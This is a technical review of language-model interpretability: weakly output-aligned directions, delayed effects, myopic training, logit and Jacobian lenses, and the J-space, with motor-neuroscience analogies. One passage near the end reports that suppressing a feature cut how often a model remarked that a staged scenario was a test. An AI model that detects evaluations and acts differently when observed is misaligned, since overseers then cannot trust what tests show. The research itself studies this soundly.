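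A state in one layer can reach later positions only through attention in higher layers. After the last attention layer, the only remaining route to later tokens is the generated token, which becomes the model's next input. Information that matters only for later tokens must therefore be in place before that layer, and it has no use afterwards.

The generated token also complicates measurement, because once one token differs between two runs, the model is continuing a different text and everything after it may differ too. An experimenter can isolate the effect that travels through attention by feeding both runs the same text and comparing the predicted probabilities at each position. For a small push $v$, the counterpart of the Gramian's total is $\sum_i \lVert J_i v \rVert^2$, where $J_i$ is the derivative of the logits at position $i$ with respect to the pushed state. The Jacobian lens averages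 related derivatives over many texts and also includes later tokens.

### Preparing a movement without making it

Motor cortex relies on delayed effects. When a monkey knows where it will reach but has to wait for a signal to move, its motor cortex already shows activity related to the movement while its muscles stay still.

A gate that blocks the command could explain why preparatory activity doesn't cause movement. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* (2013) discusses an alternative in which the brain needs no gate. Many different patterns of activity in one area should have exactly the same effect on the area it projects to. If preparatory activity varies only among such patterns, it can change without causing movement.

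*Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) describes a 2014 test of this idea by Kaufman and colleagues. Monkeys saw a target but had to wait for a trigger before making a straight or curved reach. Activity in primary motor and dorsal premotor cortex stayed in "movement-null" dimensions until just before the reach, when it entered "movement-potent" ones. Later work found that preparatory and movement activity occupy orthogonal dimensions. Lebedev considers the model novel but notes that it appears to contradict some earlier results.

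A model of arm control shows how activity weakly aligned with the output can affect the output later. Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021), in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, simulated 200 neurons whose activity sets the torques at two joints through a linear readout. They fitted a starting state for each of eight reaches and required the readout to be zero for all of them. Each starting state therefore has no immediate effect on the arm, but it determines the reach that follows.

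A direction's "prospective potency" is the total squared error in torque during the movement after the starting state is pushed a fixed distance along that direction. For a linear network, the Gramian gives this total. Only about eight dimensions had much potency. A readout with two outputs can respond immediately to at most two dimensions, so at least six dimensions of that eight-dimensional space affect the output only later. Most of the remaining 190 or so dimensions don't matter to the output at any time. Pushes along some of them change the network's later activity considerably but cancel in the readout, while others die out. An experimenter who sees a push change later activity therefore still has to check the output.

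In Kao and colleagues' simulations, the hand drifted substantially during preparation, even though the starting states had zero alignment with the output. The network produced very small torques on its way to those states, and the arm's mechanics integrated them twice. Kao and colleagues therefore set the torques to zero during preparation, which amounts to a gate. They did this to avoid modelling the spinal reflexes that hold posture, but the drift shows that the effects of weak alignment can add up over time.

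Preparation for eye movements doesn't seem to stay in movement-null dimensions, at least in a frontal area that helps monkeys follow moving targets. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, recorded from this area while monkeys fixated a still spot. Activity rose during fixation and predicted eye movement at a time when the eyes weren't moving.

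They propose that the area controls a gain. If the eye command is the gain multiplied by the visual motion, raising the gain does not move the eyes while the target is still. To measure the gain, they moved the target briefly during fixation, for 50 milliseconds at 5 degrees per second. The eyes responded more strongly to this motion when it came later in fixation, as the preparatory activity grew. Eye speed also reached 3.02 degrees per second when the monkeys expected fast targets, compared with 2.27 when they expected slow ones. The neural and behavioural data came from the same two monkeys but from separate experiments, so the parallel between them is correlational.

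The pulse experiment suggests a method for artificial networks too. A direction may have no effect until a particular input arrives, and waiting won't reveal it. Similarly, an attention key has no effect on later tokens until a query matches it. An experimenter can test for such a role by adding an input that requires the network to use the stored information.

### Information held for later tokens

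Language models also store information that later tokens use, and Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for this. In *pre-caching*, a model computes something because it will help later, even though it is useless for the current prediction. In the *breadcrumbs* account, the features that help the current prediction happen to help later ones too, so the model doesn't need to prepare anything extra for later tokens.

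To separate them, the team changed the training. Normally, training uses the error at one token to also adjust how the model computes the earlier states that contributed to the error. *Myopic training* blocks that adjustment, so the model learns to compute each state only for the prediction at its own token. Later tokens can still use the information in earlier states.

The first experiment uses a task in which it helps to compute values before they are needed. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. It must output $x_n$ when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ doesn't help with the output there, but it saves the model from computing ten sines at once later.

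The normally trained model did compute $\sin(10x_n)$. When the switch was on 30% of the time, its normalised loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. A linear probe recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from the state after the first layer. The probe couldn't have calculated the sine from $x_n$, because the two are almost uncorrelated. The model learned to compute the sine even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored values were never used.

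The final states in this model also illustrate weak alignment directly. They still contained $\sin(10x_n)$ and many of the earlier inputs, along directions separate from the one that held the required sum, and only the readout removed this extra information.

In ordinary text, breadcrumbs explained most of the benefit of earlier states. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. The average loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that couldn't use earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept 94% of the improvement that access to earlier positions provides. In another test, a new model predicted each token while a frozen, normally trained model supplied the earlier states. The new model didn't have to prepare for later tokens, but its loss was only 0.02 lower than the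 normal model's, so this preparation makes the normal model only slightly worse at predicting the next token.

The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models started from normally trained checkpoints, so the gap may also reflect how readily models of different sizes adapt to the new training. Even the largest is small by current standards. The result suggests that pre-caching matters more in current models, but it doesn't show how much more.

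Neither account implies how closely a direction aligns with the readout. A breadcrumb can be an intermediate result that helps the current prediction only through later layers, in which case it may be as weakly aligned as information stored for future predictions.

#### Same next token, different futures

Some information doesn't affect the next token but determines a later one. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle started has to work it out from the bits.

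After "01", the next bit must be the random one. After "10", the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both contexts therefore give a 50% chance that the next bit is 0. The bit after that is always 0 in the first context, but in the second it is 1 with probability 3/4. An observer's probabilities for the source's hidden position, called a *belief state*, therefore differ between the two contexts even though the next-token predictions are the same. A direction that distinguishes these belief states need not align with the current output.

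Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a harder source, which produces two random bits and then their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Linear regression recovered the belief states well from the residual stream when it used activations from all the layers together, but not from the final layer or any other single layer. For a source where different beliefs lead to different next-token predictions, the final layer did represent the beliefs well. This is consistent with beliefs taking effect through attention, because attention at later positions doesn't use the final layer's output.

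In the exclusive-or source, distances between the recovered states matched those between true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched those between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The first figure is high largely because the team fitted the regression to the belief states. The results show that a linear probe can recover distinctions beyond those in the next-token predictions, but not that these distinctions dominate the activity.

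The team didn't test whether the model uses the recovered beliefs. They also note that a hand-built transformer solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. The argument for stored beliefs is weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens and recompute what it needs, while a recurrent network has to carry everything in its current state.

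#### Planned rhymes and persistent directions

Rhyme planning provides causal evidence of a longer delay. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for possible rhyme words before it starts the line that will end with one of them. Suppressing one of these features or adding another changed how the model ended the line, and often the words leading up to the ending. Such a feature affects a token several positions later, but the delay alone doesn't show how closely the feature's direction aligns with the unembedding.

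Persistence, or how long activity along a direction stays correlated from token to token, is a separate property. Preliminary measurements from June 2026 tracked it in one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The 90th percentile was one token for random directions and principal components. For directions chosen for their persistence, it was 17 tokens on new documents and fell to one when the tokens were shuffled. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the persistence above the random level, and many of them seemed to track the style, source or formatting of a web page.

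These measurements show how long activity lasts but not whether later predictions depend on it. An effect can also be delayed without persistent activity, because an attention head can retrieve information from a position twenty tokens back even if no state in between contains it.

### Rotating part of the state at every token

Guda makes the strongest claim about timing in transformers, which is that some directions control the immediate output and others control the output several tokens later. The evidence comes from rotating the parts of the residual stream described earlier. D and S are the first two groups of high-variance directions after removing the predicted token's row, and F is everything else.

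Ten instruction-tuned models each continued 80 story openings for 64 tokens, always choosing the most probable token. At every generated token, Guda applied the same random rotation to one part of the state about 70% of the way through the layers. A third test rotated the highest-variance directions within F. The table gives the average number of tokens before the output first differed from normal, excluding the few outputs that never changed.

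| Part rotated | Dimensions | First token changed | Matching tokens before the first change | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 64.0% | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| S | 16 | 28.2% | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| Top directions in F | 33–51 | 23.1% | 6.52 | 6.5% |

The average change came 4.46 tokens later for S than for D (95% confidence interval 2.32 to 6.60), and it came later in all ten models. S and the top of F differed by only 0.89 tokens, with an interval that included zero. Rotating 12 random directions had a weaker and later effect than any of the three.

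Rotating D also had a different kind of effect from rotating S. When Guda rotated D, the models often stopped telling the story and commented on it or offered writing advice. When Guda rotated S, they usually still told a story, but its content changed. Guda concludes that D controls how a response is framed and S influences how it continues.

### Later or merely weaker?

A weaker disturbance could produce the same order without any difference in timing. Guda reapplied the rotation at every token, so a first change at the sixth token may be the immediate effect of the rotation at that token.

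The following calculation, which is not Guda's, tests this account. Suppose a rotation has the same chance $p$ of changing each token, independently of the others. The average number of matching tokens before the first change is then

$$\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Setting $p$ to the share of first tokens that changed gives the third column below.

| Part rotated | Observed | Constant chance | Chance halves after the first token |
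|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.17 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| S | 5.63 | 2.55 | 5.09 |
| Top directions in F | 6.52 | 3.33 | 6.66 |

The constant chance gives delays in the ratio 1 : 4.5 : 5.9, close to the observed 1 : 4.8 : 5.6, but the delays are only about half as long as observed. If the chance halves after the first token, all the delays double and match the data closely. This version also predicts medians of 0, 3 and 4 tokens, compared with the observed 0, 3 and 3.

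The halving was chosen to fit the data, but the same factor works for all three parts, and it has plausible explanations. Prompts whose first token stays the same are probably harder to disturb. The first word of a reply may also be unusually easy to change, because a model can respond to a story opening in many ways. The averages therefore give little reason to think that S acts later than D rather than more weakly.

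Guda's earlier experiments on F support this. When Guda scrambled F once early in the network, the first change came after 4.10 tokens on average. When Guda halved F instead, it came after 18.03. About 70% of the way through the layers, the averages were 1.49 and 10.40. Both edits changed the same part of the state, and the edit that moved it less had the later effect. This shows that delays can differ even when the direction is the same, although it doesn't isolate the effect of strength, because scrambling and halving are different kinds of change.

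The results for GPT-OSS 120B fit the simple account less well. Rotating S changed the first token more often than rotating D did (36.2% against 28.8%), but the first change came later on average (3.80 tokens against 1.55). If the two rotations differed only in strength, rotating S should have changed the output sooner. Guda notes that both GPT-OSS models behave unusually in several tests, so this exception needs replication.

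The other is the change in framing. An early change is more likely to turn a story into writing advice, because the first words largely determine the kind of response. But from D to S, the rate of immediate changes fell by a factor of 2.3, while the rate of responses of a different kind fell by a factor of 4.8, so timing alone doesn't explain the difference. A stronger disturbance might also change the framing more often.

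Another possible reason D acts quickly is that it is partly aligned with the output, since it can contain the difference between two candidate tokens, as shown earlier. If so, the comparison with S doesn't contrast two weakly aligned groups. Measuring how much a step along each group changes the logits would settle this.

#### A test with matched strength

To tell whether an effect is delayed or weak, an experimenter should disturb D or S once, at one position, feed the disturbed and undisturbed runs the same text, and measure how far their predictions diverge at that position and each later one. Unlike looking for the first changed token, measuring divergence doesn't depend on whether the disturbance changes which token is most probable.

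The next step is to adjust the size of each disturbance until both cause the same average divergence in the immediate prediction. Matching only the distance moved isn't enough, because equally long steps can have very different immediate effects. If the later effects also match, the original difference in timing was probably a difference in strength. If S has a larger effect several tokens later, it has a delayed role that D lacks. Repeating the test with random directions would show how much delay is typical.

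If later effects remain, the experimenter can restore the original keys and values at the disturbed position, so that later tokens attend to the originals. Any effects this removes must have reached later tokens through attention to that position.

In the two-dimensional example, a push along the readout changes the output by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the second push changes it by 0, 2 and 2. No rescaling makes these two curves match. Because the second push has no immediate effect, we would match the pushes by their total effect instead. If D and S differ in timing, their curves should also differ in shape.

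### State that is one token old

Guda also tested whether F has to be up to date. At each generated token, again about 70% of the way through the layers, Guda replaced F with its value from the previous token and left the other parts current. In all ten models, every output differed from the normal one by the second token, and only about 1% of the text matched. Inserting the current F left the outputs unchanged, so the procedure itself did not cause the differences. Guda tried values two, three and five tokens old in two of the models, and they were no worse than values one token old.

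This intervention is severe because replacing F replaces almost the whole state. D and S stay current, but Guda chose their axes to capture differences between prompts, and much of what changes from one token to the next may lie outside them. The model must then predict the next token from a state that mostly describes the previous position, where the correct prediction was different. We would expect this to fail under almost any account of how transformers work. Using older values does no further damage, which fits this explanation because they also describe the wrong position.

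Part of F hardly changes during generation. Guda split F into its average over the generated text and the remainder, which varies from token to token. The average accounted for 30% to 82% of F's squared length, depending on the model. If the remainders at successive tokens are unrelated, replacing F with its previous value changes it by about 0.6 to 1.2 times its typical length, which is a large disturbance even in the model where F is most stable.

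Guda attributes the failure to the changing part but acknowledges not having replaced that part separately. An experimenter could replace that part alone and compare the result with an equally large change elsewhere in F. Replacing the entire state with its previous value would also provide a useful comparison. If that did no more damage than replacing only F, keeping D and S current would have made no difference.

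The last experiment targeted the changing part more directly. Guda found the principal components of F's movement from token to token and rotated the first 64 of them at every token (10 in Mistral 7B). This made the text incoherent in 92.3% of the outputs that Guda classified, ranging from 58.8% to 100% across models. Rotating D, S or the top directions in F had made only 4% to 9% of outputs incoherent.

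These directions clearly matter to generation, but the comparison again matches neither the number of dimensions nor the size of the change. Guda selected the components because they vary most between tokens, so they probably carry much of what distinguishes the current token from the previous one. Guda estimates that 64 of them capture essentially all of this variation.

The directions that vary most from step to step may not be weakly aligned with the output either. The predicted token changes at nearly every step, so these directions could include differences between the unembedding rows of successive predicted tokens. Before treating the incoherent text as evidence about weakly aligned directions, an analyst would have to remove the part of each rotation that changes the logits directly and check whether the rest still makes the text incoherent.

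## How much of a model can be read through its output vocabulary

Interventions can show that activity along a direction matters, but not what it represents. The output vocabulary can supply labels, because each row of the unembedding matrix corresponds to a token. An analyst who finds activity along the row for "Paris" can immediately form a hypothesis without training a probe. This approach is limited because the model applies these rows only at the end, after most of its computation.

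### Splitting a logit into direct effects

*Direct logit attribution* applies the rows to individual components. The final state is the sum of the embedding and every component's update, so its dot product with a row splits the same way. If component $k$ adds $c_k$ and the final normalisation divides by $\sigma$, then token $i$'s logit, measured from the average logit, is

$$z_i = \sum_k \frac{w_i \cdot c_k}{\sigma},$$

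apart from any constant that the normalisation adds. Each term is one component's direct effect. The sum is exact if $\sigma$ comes from the same run. The terms can have opposite signs: contributions of 5, −3 and 2 give a logit of 4, so one component supplies 125% of it.

Removing a component also changes $\sigma$ and the later components, as in Oskin's removals, so the component's term does not equal the amount that would be lost without it.

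The method also attributes the whole effect of a chain of components to the last one. Suppose component A stores which name came first, along a direction orthogonal to every row of the unembedding matrix, and component B uses this to add 4 to the logit for "Mary". B has a direct effect of 4 and A has none, although removing either one eliminates the whole increase. Direct effects can therefore add up to the full logit while omitting components that it depends on.

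### Decoding intermediate states

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's last steps to the state at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the later layers added nothing. Treating it as a description of what the state represents requires a further assumption, that a direction stands for the same token at layer $\ell$ as at the end.

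Decoding a model's hidden states through its output vocabulary often fails in the middle of the network. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) decoded every layer of Gemma-2-2B on a Wikipedia article. The early states decoded to the current token, as expected in a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Many of the middle states decoded to unrelated fragments such as "AnchorStyles" and "lenker". Across 1,000 passages, the decoded tokens began to match the next token more often than the current one around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar shifts at other depths. But Lys and colleagues checked only for the current and next tokens, so a state that decoded to an intermediate concept would have counted as a failure.

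The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows for a change of coordinates between layers. It computes

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big),$$

with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias $b_\ell$ trained to match the model's final prediction. This makes it a good early predictor of the output and a poor guide to the steps in between, because training favours anything in the state that correlates with the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give the example of a question that a model answers with "red" after working out "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers. In the first third of the network its matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the bias, which is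 the same for every text.

### The Jacobian lens

A lens can instead use derivatives, which measure what a state causes. Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, take the state at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ and calculate how a small change to it would alter the final state at that position and every later one. The resulting matrix of derivatives is a Jacobian. The *Jacobian lens* averages it over positions and texts:

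$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Their default version uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. They decode a state $h_\ell$ by computing $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity.

The formula averages over later positions, but the published pseudocode sums over them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) also uses a sum in its lenses for 23 open language models. If every pair of positions counts equally and all passages have the same length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which normalisation removes.

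Averaging over texts separates a concept from its use in one prompt. When the question is about a planet's colour, a small push towards "Mars" makes the model more likely to say "red". In other texts, the same push might make "rover" or "orbit" more likely. In all these contexts, the model becomes more likely to say "Mars" at some point, so the average retains that effect.

The same averaging can completely hide any influence whose sign depends on context. In the toy exclusive-or network, a small increase in $x_1$ lowers the output when both inputs are +1 and raises it when both are −1, so the average derivative is zero. The Jacobian lens would miss $x_1$, although the output depends on it.

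At each layer, a token's *J-lens vector* is the direction that most increases the token's score, on average, for a step of a given size. It equals $J_\ell^{T}u_t$, where $u_t$ is the unembedding row of token $t$. Murphy and Brostow point out that the angles between these vectors depend on the coordinates used for the hidden state, and that only their dot products with changes in the state are independent of the coordinates. J-lens vectors thus resemble the extraction filters behind linear probes, because they measure a concept's influence but needn't point in the direction the state moves when the concept appears.

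The readings can also show only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" isn't a single token in the models that Gurnee's team studied, so it appears only as "black".

### Intermediate concepts in the middle layers

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with depth measured from 0 to 100. Before about 38, the readings were mostly noise. From 38 to about 92, they often named concepts that were in neither the prompt nor the next token, and after that they mostly gave the next token. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked high in the readings from the middle layers before the model answered "8". In a larger model, Opus 4.5, the result of each step in $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$ appeared in order, with 21 at a depth of about 71, then 42 about eight points later, and 49 in the last layers.

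Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they located the band mostly with statistics from the lens, so the early noise could be a failure of the lens. Two checks did not depend on the lens. In the first, they replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. The state tracked the mixture gradually in early layers, but switched sharply to one country or the other from a depth of about 38. In the second, they changed the arithmetic results using differences between average states. Changing 21 altered the answer only around a depth of 71, and changing 42 did so only around 79.

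In the first third of the network, J-lens vectors were nearly orthogonal to the unembedding rows of the same tokens. Their average cosine with those rows rose to about 0.7 between depths of 38 and 58 and approached 1 in the last layers. The earliest readable concepts therefore lie along directions weakly aligned with the output, while later ones align well with the row for their own word. The vector for "spider" can lie close to the row for "spider" while being nearly orthogonal to the row for "8". Guda, who measured alignment only against the predicted token's row, would have counted that vector as weakly aligned when the predicted token was "8".

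### A small part with a large effect

J-lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the state and generally span it, so any state can be written as a combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of states that can be formed by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. In the middle layers, the J-space component of the activity accounted for at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could explain.

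To test whether the model uses it, they measured the state's coordinates along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values and left the rest of the state alone. The model then answered "6". On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer implied by the new concept in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Next they compared the J-space with everything outside it. In one test, the model selected an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. For each item, they took the model's average state after "Tell me about" and the item's name, subtracted the average for other items, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then used each part separately to swap one item for another, scaling all the changes to the same size. A similar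 test used two-step questions, where the part inside the J-space held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance.

| What they swapped | New item among the five likeliest words | New answer most likely on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

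The last row is a clamping control. Activity outside the J-space might act by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. To test this, the team held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, and the outside activity lost most of its remaining effect.

The naming test is weaker evidence than the two-step questions. J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that promote words, so swapping them should change which word the model outputs. The clamp in that test is also nearly circular, because in the last layers a J-lens vector is almost the word's unembedding row. Holding its coordinate fixed at every layer therefore nearly fixes the word's logit, whatever happened earlier. The two-step questions avoid both problems because the answer differs from the swapped concept. On those questions, the drop from 28% to 6% supports the claim that the part outside the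 J-space works mainly through it.

Because the naming test adjusts the changes to equal size, it compares the two parts' effects per unit of length, not how much each contributes in normal operation. The inside part accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variance, so it is normally about a quarter as long as the outside part.

The small share of variance may not mean that there is a large amount of hidden processing. A share of 6% to 7% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25, close to the typical cosine between a linear probe and its activation pattern in the language models described earlier. If J-lens vectors behave like extraction filters, some of the other 93% may be the pattern that the same concept produces in the state, along with everything that usually accompanies it.

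### What the model can do without the J-space

A swap can also show when the model doesn't rely on a named concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle of the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, so a concept can be readable there without affecting the task.

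The model could continue a text with line breaks in the right places while no number for the line length appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not move the line breaks.

The team then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Even the heaviest removal barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, extracting answers from a text, judging sentiment or judging grammar. Performance on multi-step reasoning, translation, summarisation, analogies and trivia questions fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps. Most next-token predictions in ordinary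 text changed much less than the answers to multi-step questions.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the dividing line as one between automatic and flexible processing, but they acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They count simple factual recall as automatic, yet removing the J-space hurt performance on trivia questions and not on multiple-choice knowledge questions. They suggest treating independence from the J-space as a working definition of automatic processing, which would make it true by definition that automatic processing doesn't need the J-space. The format of the answer may also matter. The removal didn't disrupt the next token but did disrupt words planned for later, which puts a translation at greater risk than a single-letter answer.

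The traced arithmetic example in Sonnet 4.5 shows both kinds of processing. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, as it should. But swapping the 4 or the 17 did almost nothing, so the model seems to add them outside the J-space and make only their sum, 21, available in it. Most of the influence on the output in these traces passed through activity with no label from the output vocabulary.

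In these results, most of the variance in a model's activity lies in weakly aligned directions, which cannot be described with the output vocabulary. Models still write fluent text when the describable part is damaged, but that small part has a disproportionate effect on multi-step inference. This difference would not have been predictable from variance or the number of dimensions.

### Why words would label intermediate steps

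An outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work attributes the output vocabulary's usefulness in the middle of a network to reuse. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as "basketball" before determining which of them it will need. Many later circuits might use each fact, so it helps if they can all read it from the same direction. In some contexts the only remaining step is to output the word, which favours a direction related to the word's unembedding row.

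This account also explains why looking ahead helps. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but could plausibly appear later. In tests, versions of the lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

Two measurements of the weights fit the idea of shared directions. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but did not amplify the output directions of individual neurons more than random ones. A small set of attention heads also copied J-lens vectors between positions. Silencing these heads lowered the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, but changed only 5% of its next-token predictions, compared with 2% for random heads.

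The reviewer doubts that the J-space is the model's actual working memory and regards it as a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. The reviewer suggested that "France" and "Paris" might share a general French direction, so that swapping the country changes the capital without any two-step inference. The original experiments are evidence against this, because swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer. In Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. The reviewer considers the lens better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

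The reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on that Qwen model with a lens built from only 25 passages. On ambiguous sentences, the lens also showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Suppressing the directions for these tokens made the model worse at working out the context, although the team describes this result as preliminary.

Murphy and Brostow provide wider but less direct support. They compared how 1,456 words are arranged in the J-spaces of models from different families, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical arrangements and about 0 for unrelated ones. The score averaged 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 late in the network, compared with 0.64 for the unembedding rows alone. A rotation fitted on some words could map another word's vector into a different model, and the mapped vector could steer that model. The vectors therefore have similar structure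 across open models and can affect their behavior, but these experiments didn't test whether the vectors carry multi-step reasoning.

### What components detect and what they promote

A label from the vocabulary usually describes what a component promotes, which can be quite different from what it detects. Gurnee's team examined *transcoders*, networks that imitate a feed-forward block using rarely active features, each with separate input and output directions. One feature promoted sums ending in 95. Its input side responded both to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits were near 95, which together identify 95. An analyst who decoded only the output side would see that the feature promotes these sums but not how it identifies them.

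Labeling a feature only by the inputs that activate it can be just as misleading. One sparse-autoencoder feature was most active on technical and scientific prose, but its J-lens reading was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing the feature reduced how often Sonnet 4.5 remarked that a staged scenario was a test, from 28 of 50 responses to 10.

Most features have no clear reading in the output vocabulary. At the best layer, about 15% of the features pointed sharply towards a few J-lens vectors, not counting those that simply triggered the next word. Many of the others tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

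Training changes what components respond to as well as what they write. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) compared the weights of base models with those of versions trained to follow instructions or human preferences. For the matrices that determine where attention heads attend, it measured how much of the change lay along the 50 directions in which the input activity varied most. For the matrices that write to the residual stream, it used the 50 directions to which the unembedding is most sensitive. Over 14 comparisons, the share averaged 2.08 times the level expected by chance for the first group of matrices and only 1.10 times for the second.

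The current version of the paper shows that the pattern depends on timing in training, rather than on a difference between pretraining and preference training, as its earlier title, *Where Pretraining Writes and Alignment Reads*, suggested. The same pattern appeared late in the pretraining of Pythia-410M, and again when Ruscio and Thompson continued training that model on ordinary text, on chosen responses or on preferences. During pretraining, the writing matrices' alignment with the output peaked at 2.52 times chance around step 1,000 of 143,000, then declined to 1.30 times chance.

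The ratios describe the orientation of the changes, not which matrices changed most. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, twice the chance level is only 2.4% of the change. Later training also doesn't depend on changing the attention-directing matrices. When Ruscio and Thompson let only the writing matrices change, the model improved nearly as much as when all the matrices could change, and more than when only the attention-directing matrices could.

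Directions outside the leading 50 can also affect the output directly. Ruscio and Thompson built a direction from the unembedding rows of several target words and removed half of what the model wrote along it. Applying this intervention to only the part of the direction outside the leading 50 was enough to reduce the targets' probabilities by about three quarters, with no measurable harm to other text. A direction can therefore be weakly aligned with the leading 50 and still align well with particular words.

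### Auditing an explanation

An analyst can compare direct and total effects to check how much an output-aligned explanation leaves out. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A model's logit for the right answer is 3.0 higher than its logit for a wrong one, and an analyst claims that one attention head explains this because it promotes the right answer. The analyst replaces the head's output with its output on a matched prompt where the wrong answer would be correct, and the difference falls to 1.0, so the head's total effect is 2.0 logits. Direct logit attribution gives the head a direct effect of 0.4 logits. The remaining 1.6 logits, or 80% of the total, come through later components, which the analyst's explanation leaves out.

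To locate the missing part, the analyst repeats the replacement while holding different later components at their original activity.

| Held at original activity (invented numbers) | Fall in the lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 |
| Where later heads attend | 1.3 |
| Later feed-forward blocks | 0.9 |
| All later components and the normalisation scale | 0.4 |

Fixing where later heads attend removes 0.7 logits of the effect, and fixing the feed-forward blocks removes 1.1. These sum to 1.8, more than the 1.6 available, so some of the influence must pass through both. The analyst might then find "spider" in the head's J-lens reading and change only that coordinate. If the lead falls by 1.2, "spider" accounts for about 60% of the head's effect, compared with 20% for the original explanation.

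The 80% concerns one head on one pair of prompts, and it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation is weakly aligned with its outputs. The head may have written along the row for "spider", or acted from an earlier position where it could have no direct effect. The percentage is also hard to interpret when later components compensate for the change to the head. For example, a direct effect of 1.0 and a total effect of 0.4 would leave −150% unexplained. Reporting the indirect effect in logits, here −0.6, avoids this problem.

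The audit also has to cover components with no direct effect, because an analyst who checks only the heads that direct attribution ranks highest will miss component A in the earlier chain.

### Do output tests see a shrinking share?

Guda infers two things from the finding that the "prediction interface" doesn't gain dimensions as models get wider: tests based on outputs capture only a small part of what a model does, and the fraction of internal change visible in outputs must shrink as models grow.

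The objection is that additional dimensions needn't contain additional computation. Researchers can estimate the *intrinsic dimension* of a set of states, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position among nearby states. It is one for the ring of head-direction activity described earlier. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of about 19 to 22 in six models, although their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found values between 5 and 38 for widths of 768 to 4,096, with no dependence on model size. If the number of directions in use stays roughly constant as width grows, the visible fraction of the activity may not shrink, even though the visible fraction of the width does. Guda's own measurements are consistent with this, since the effective dimension of the background didn't grow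 with width either.

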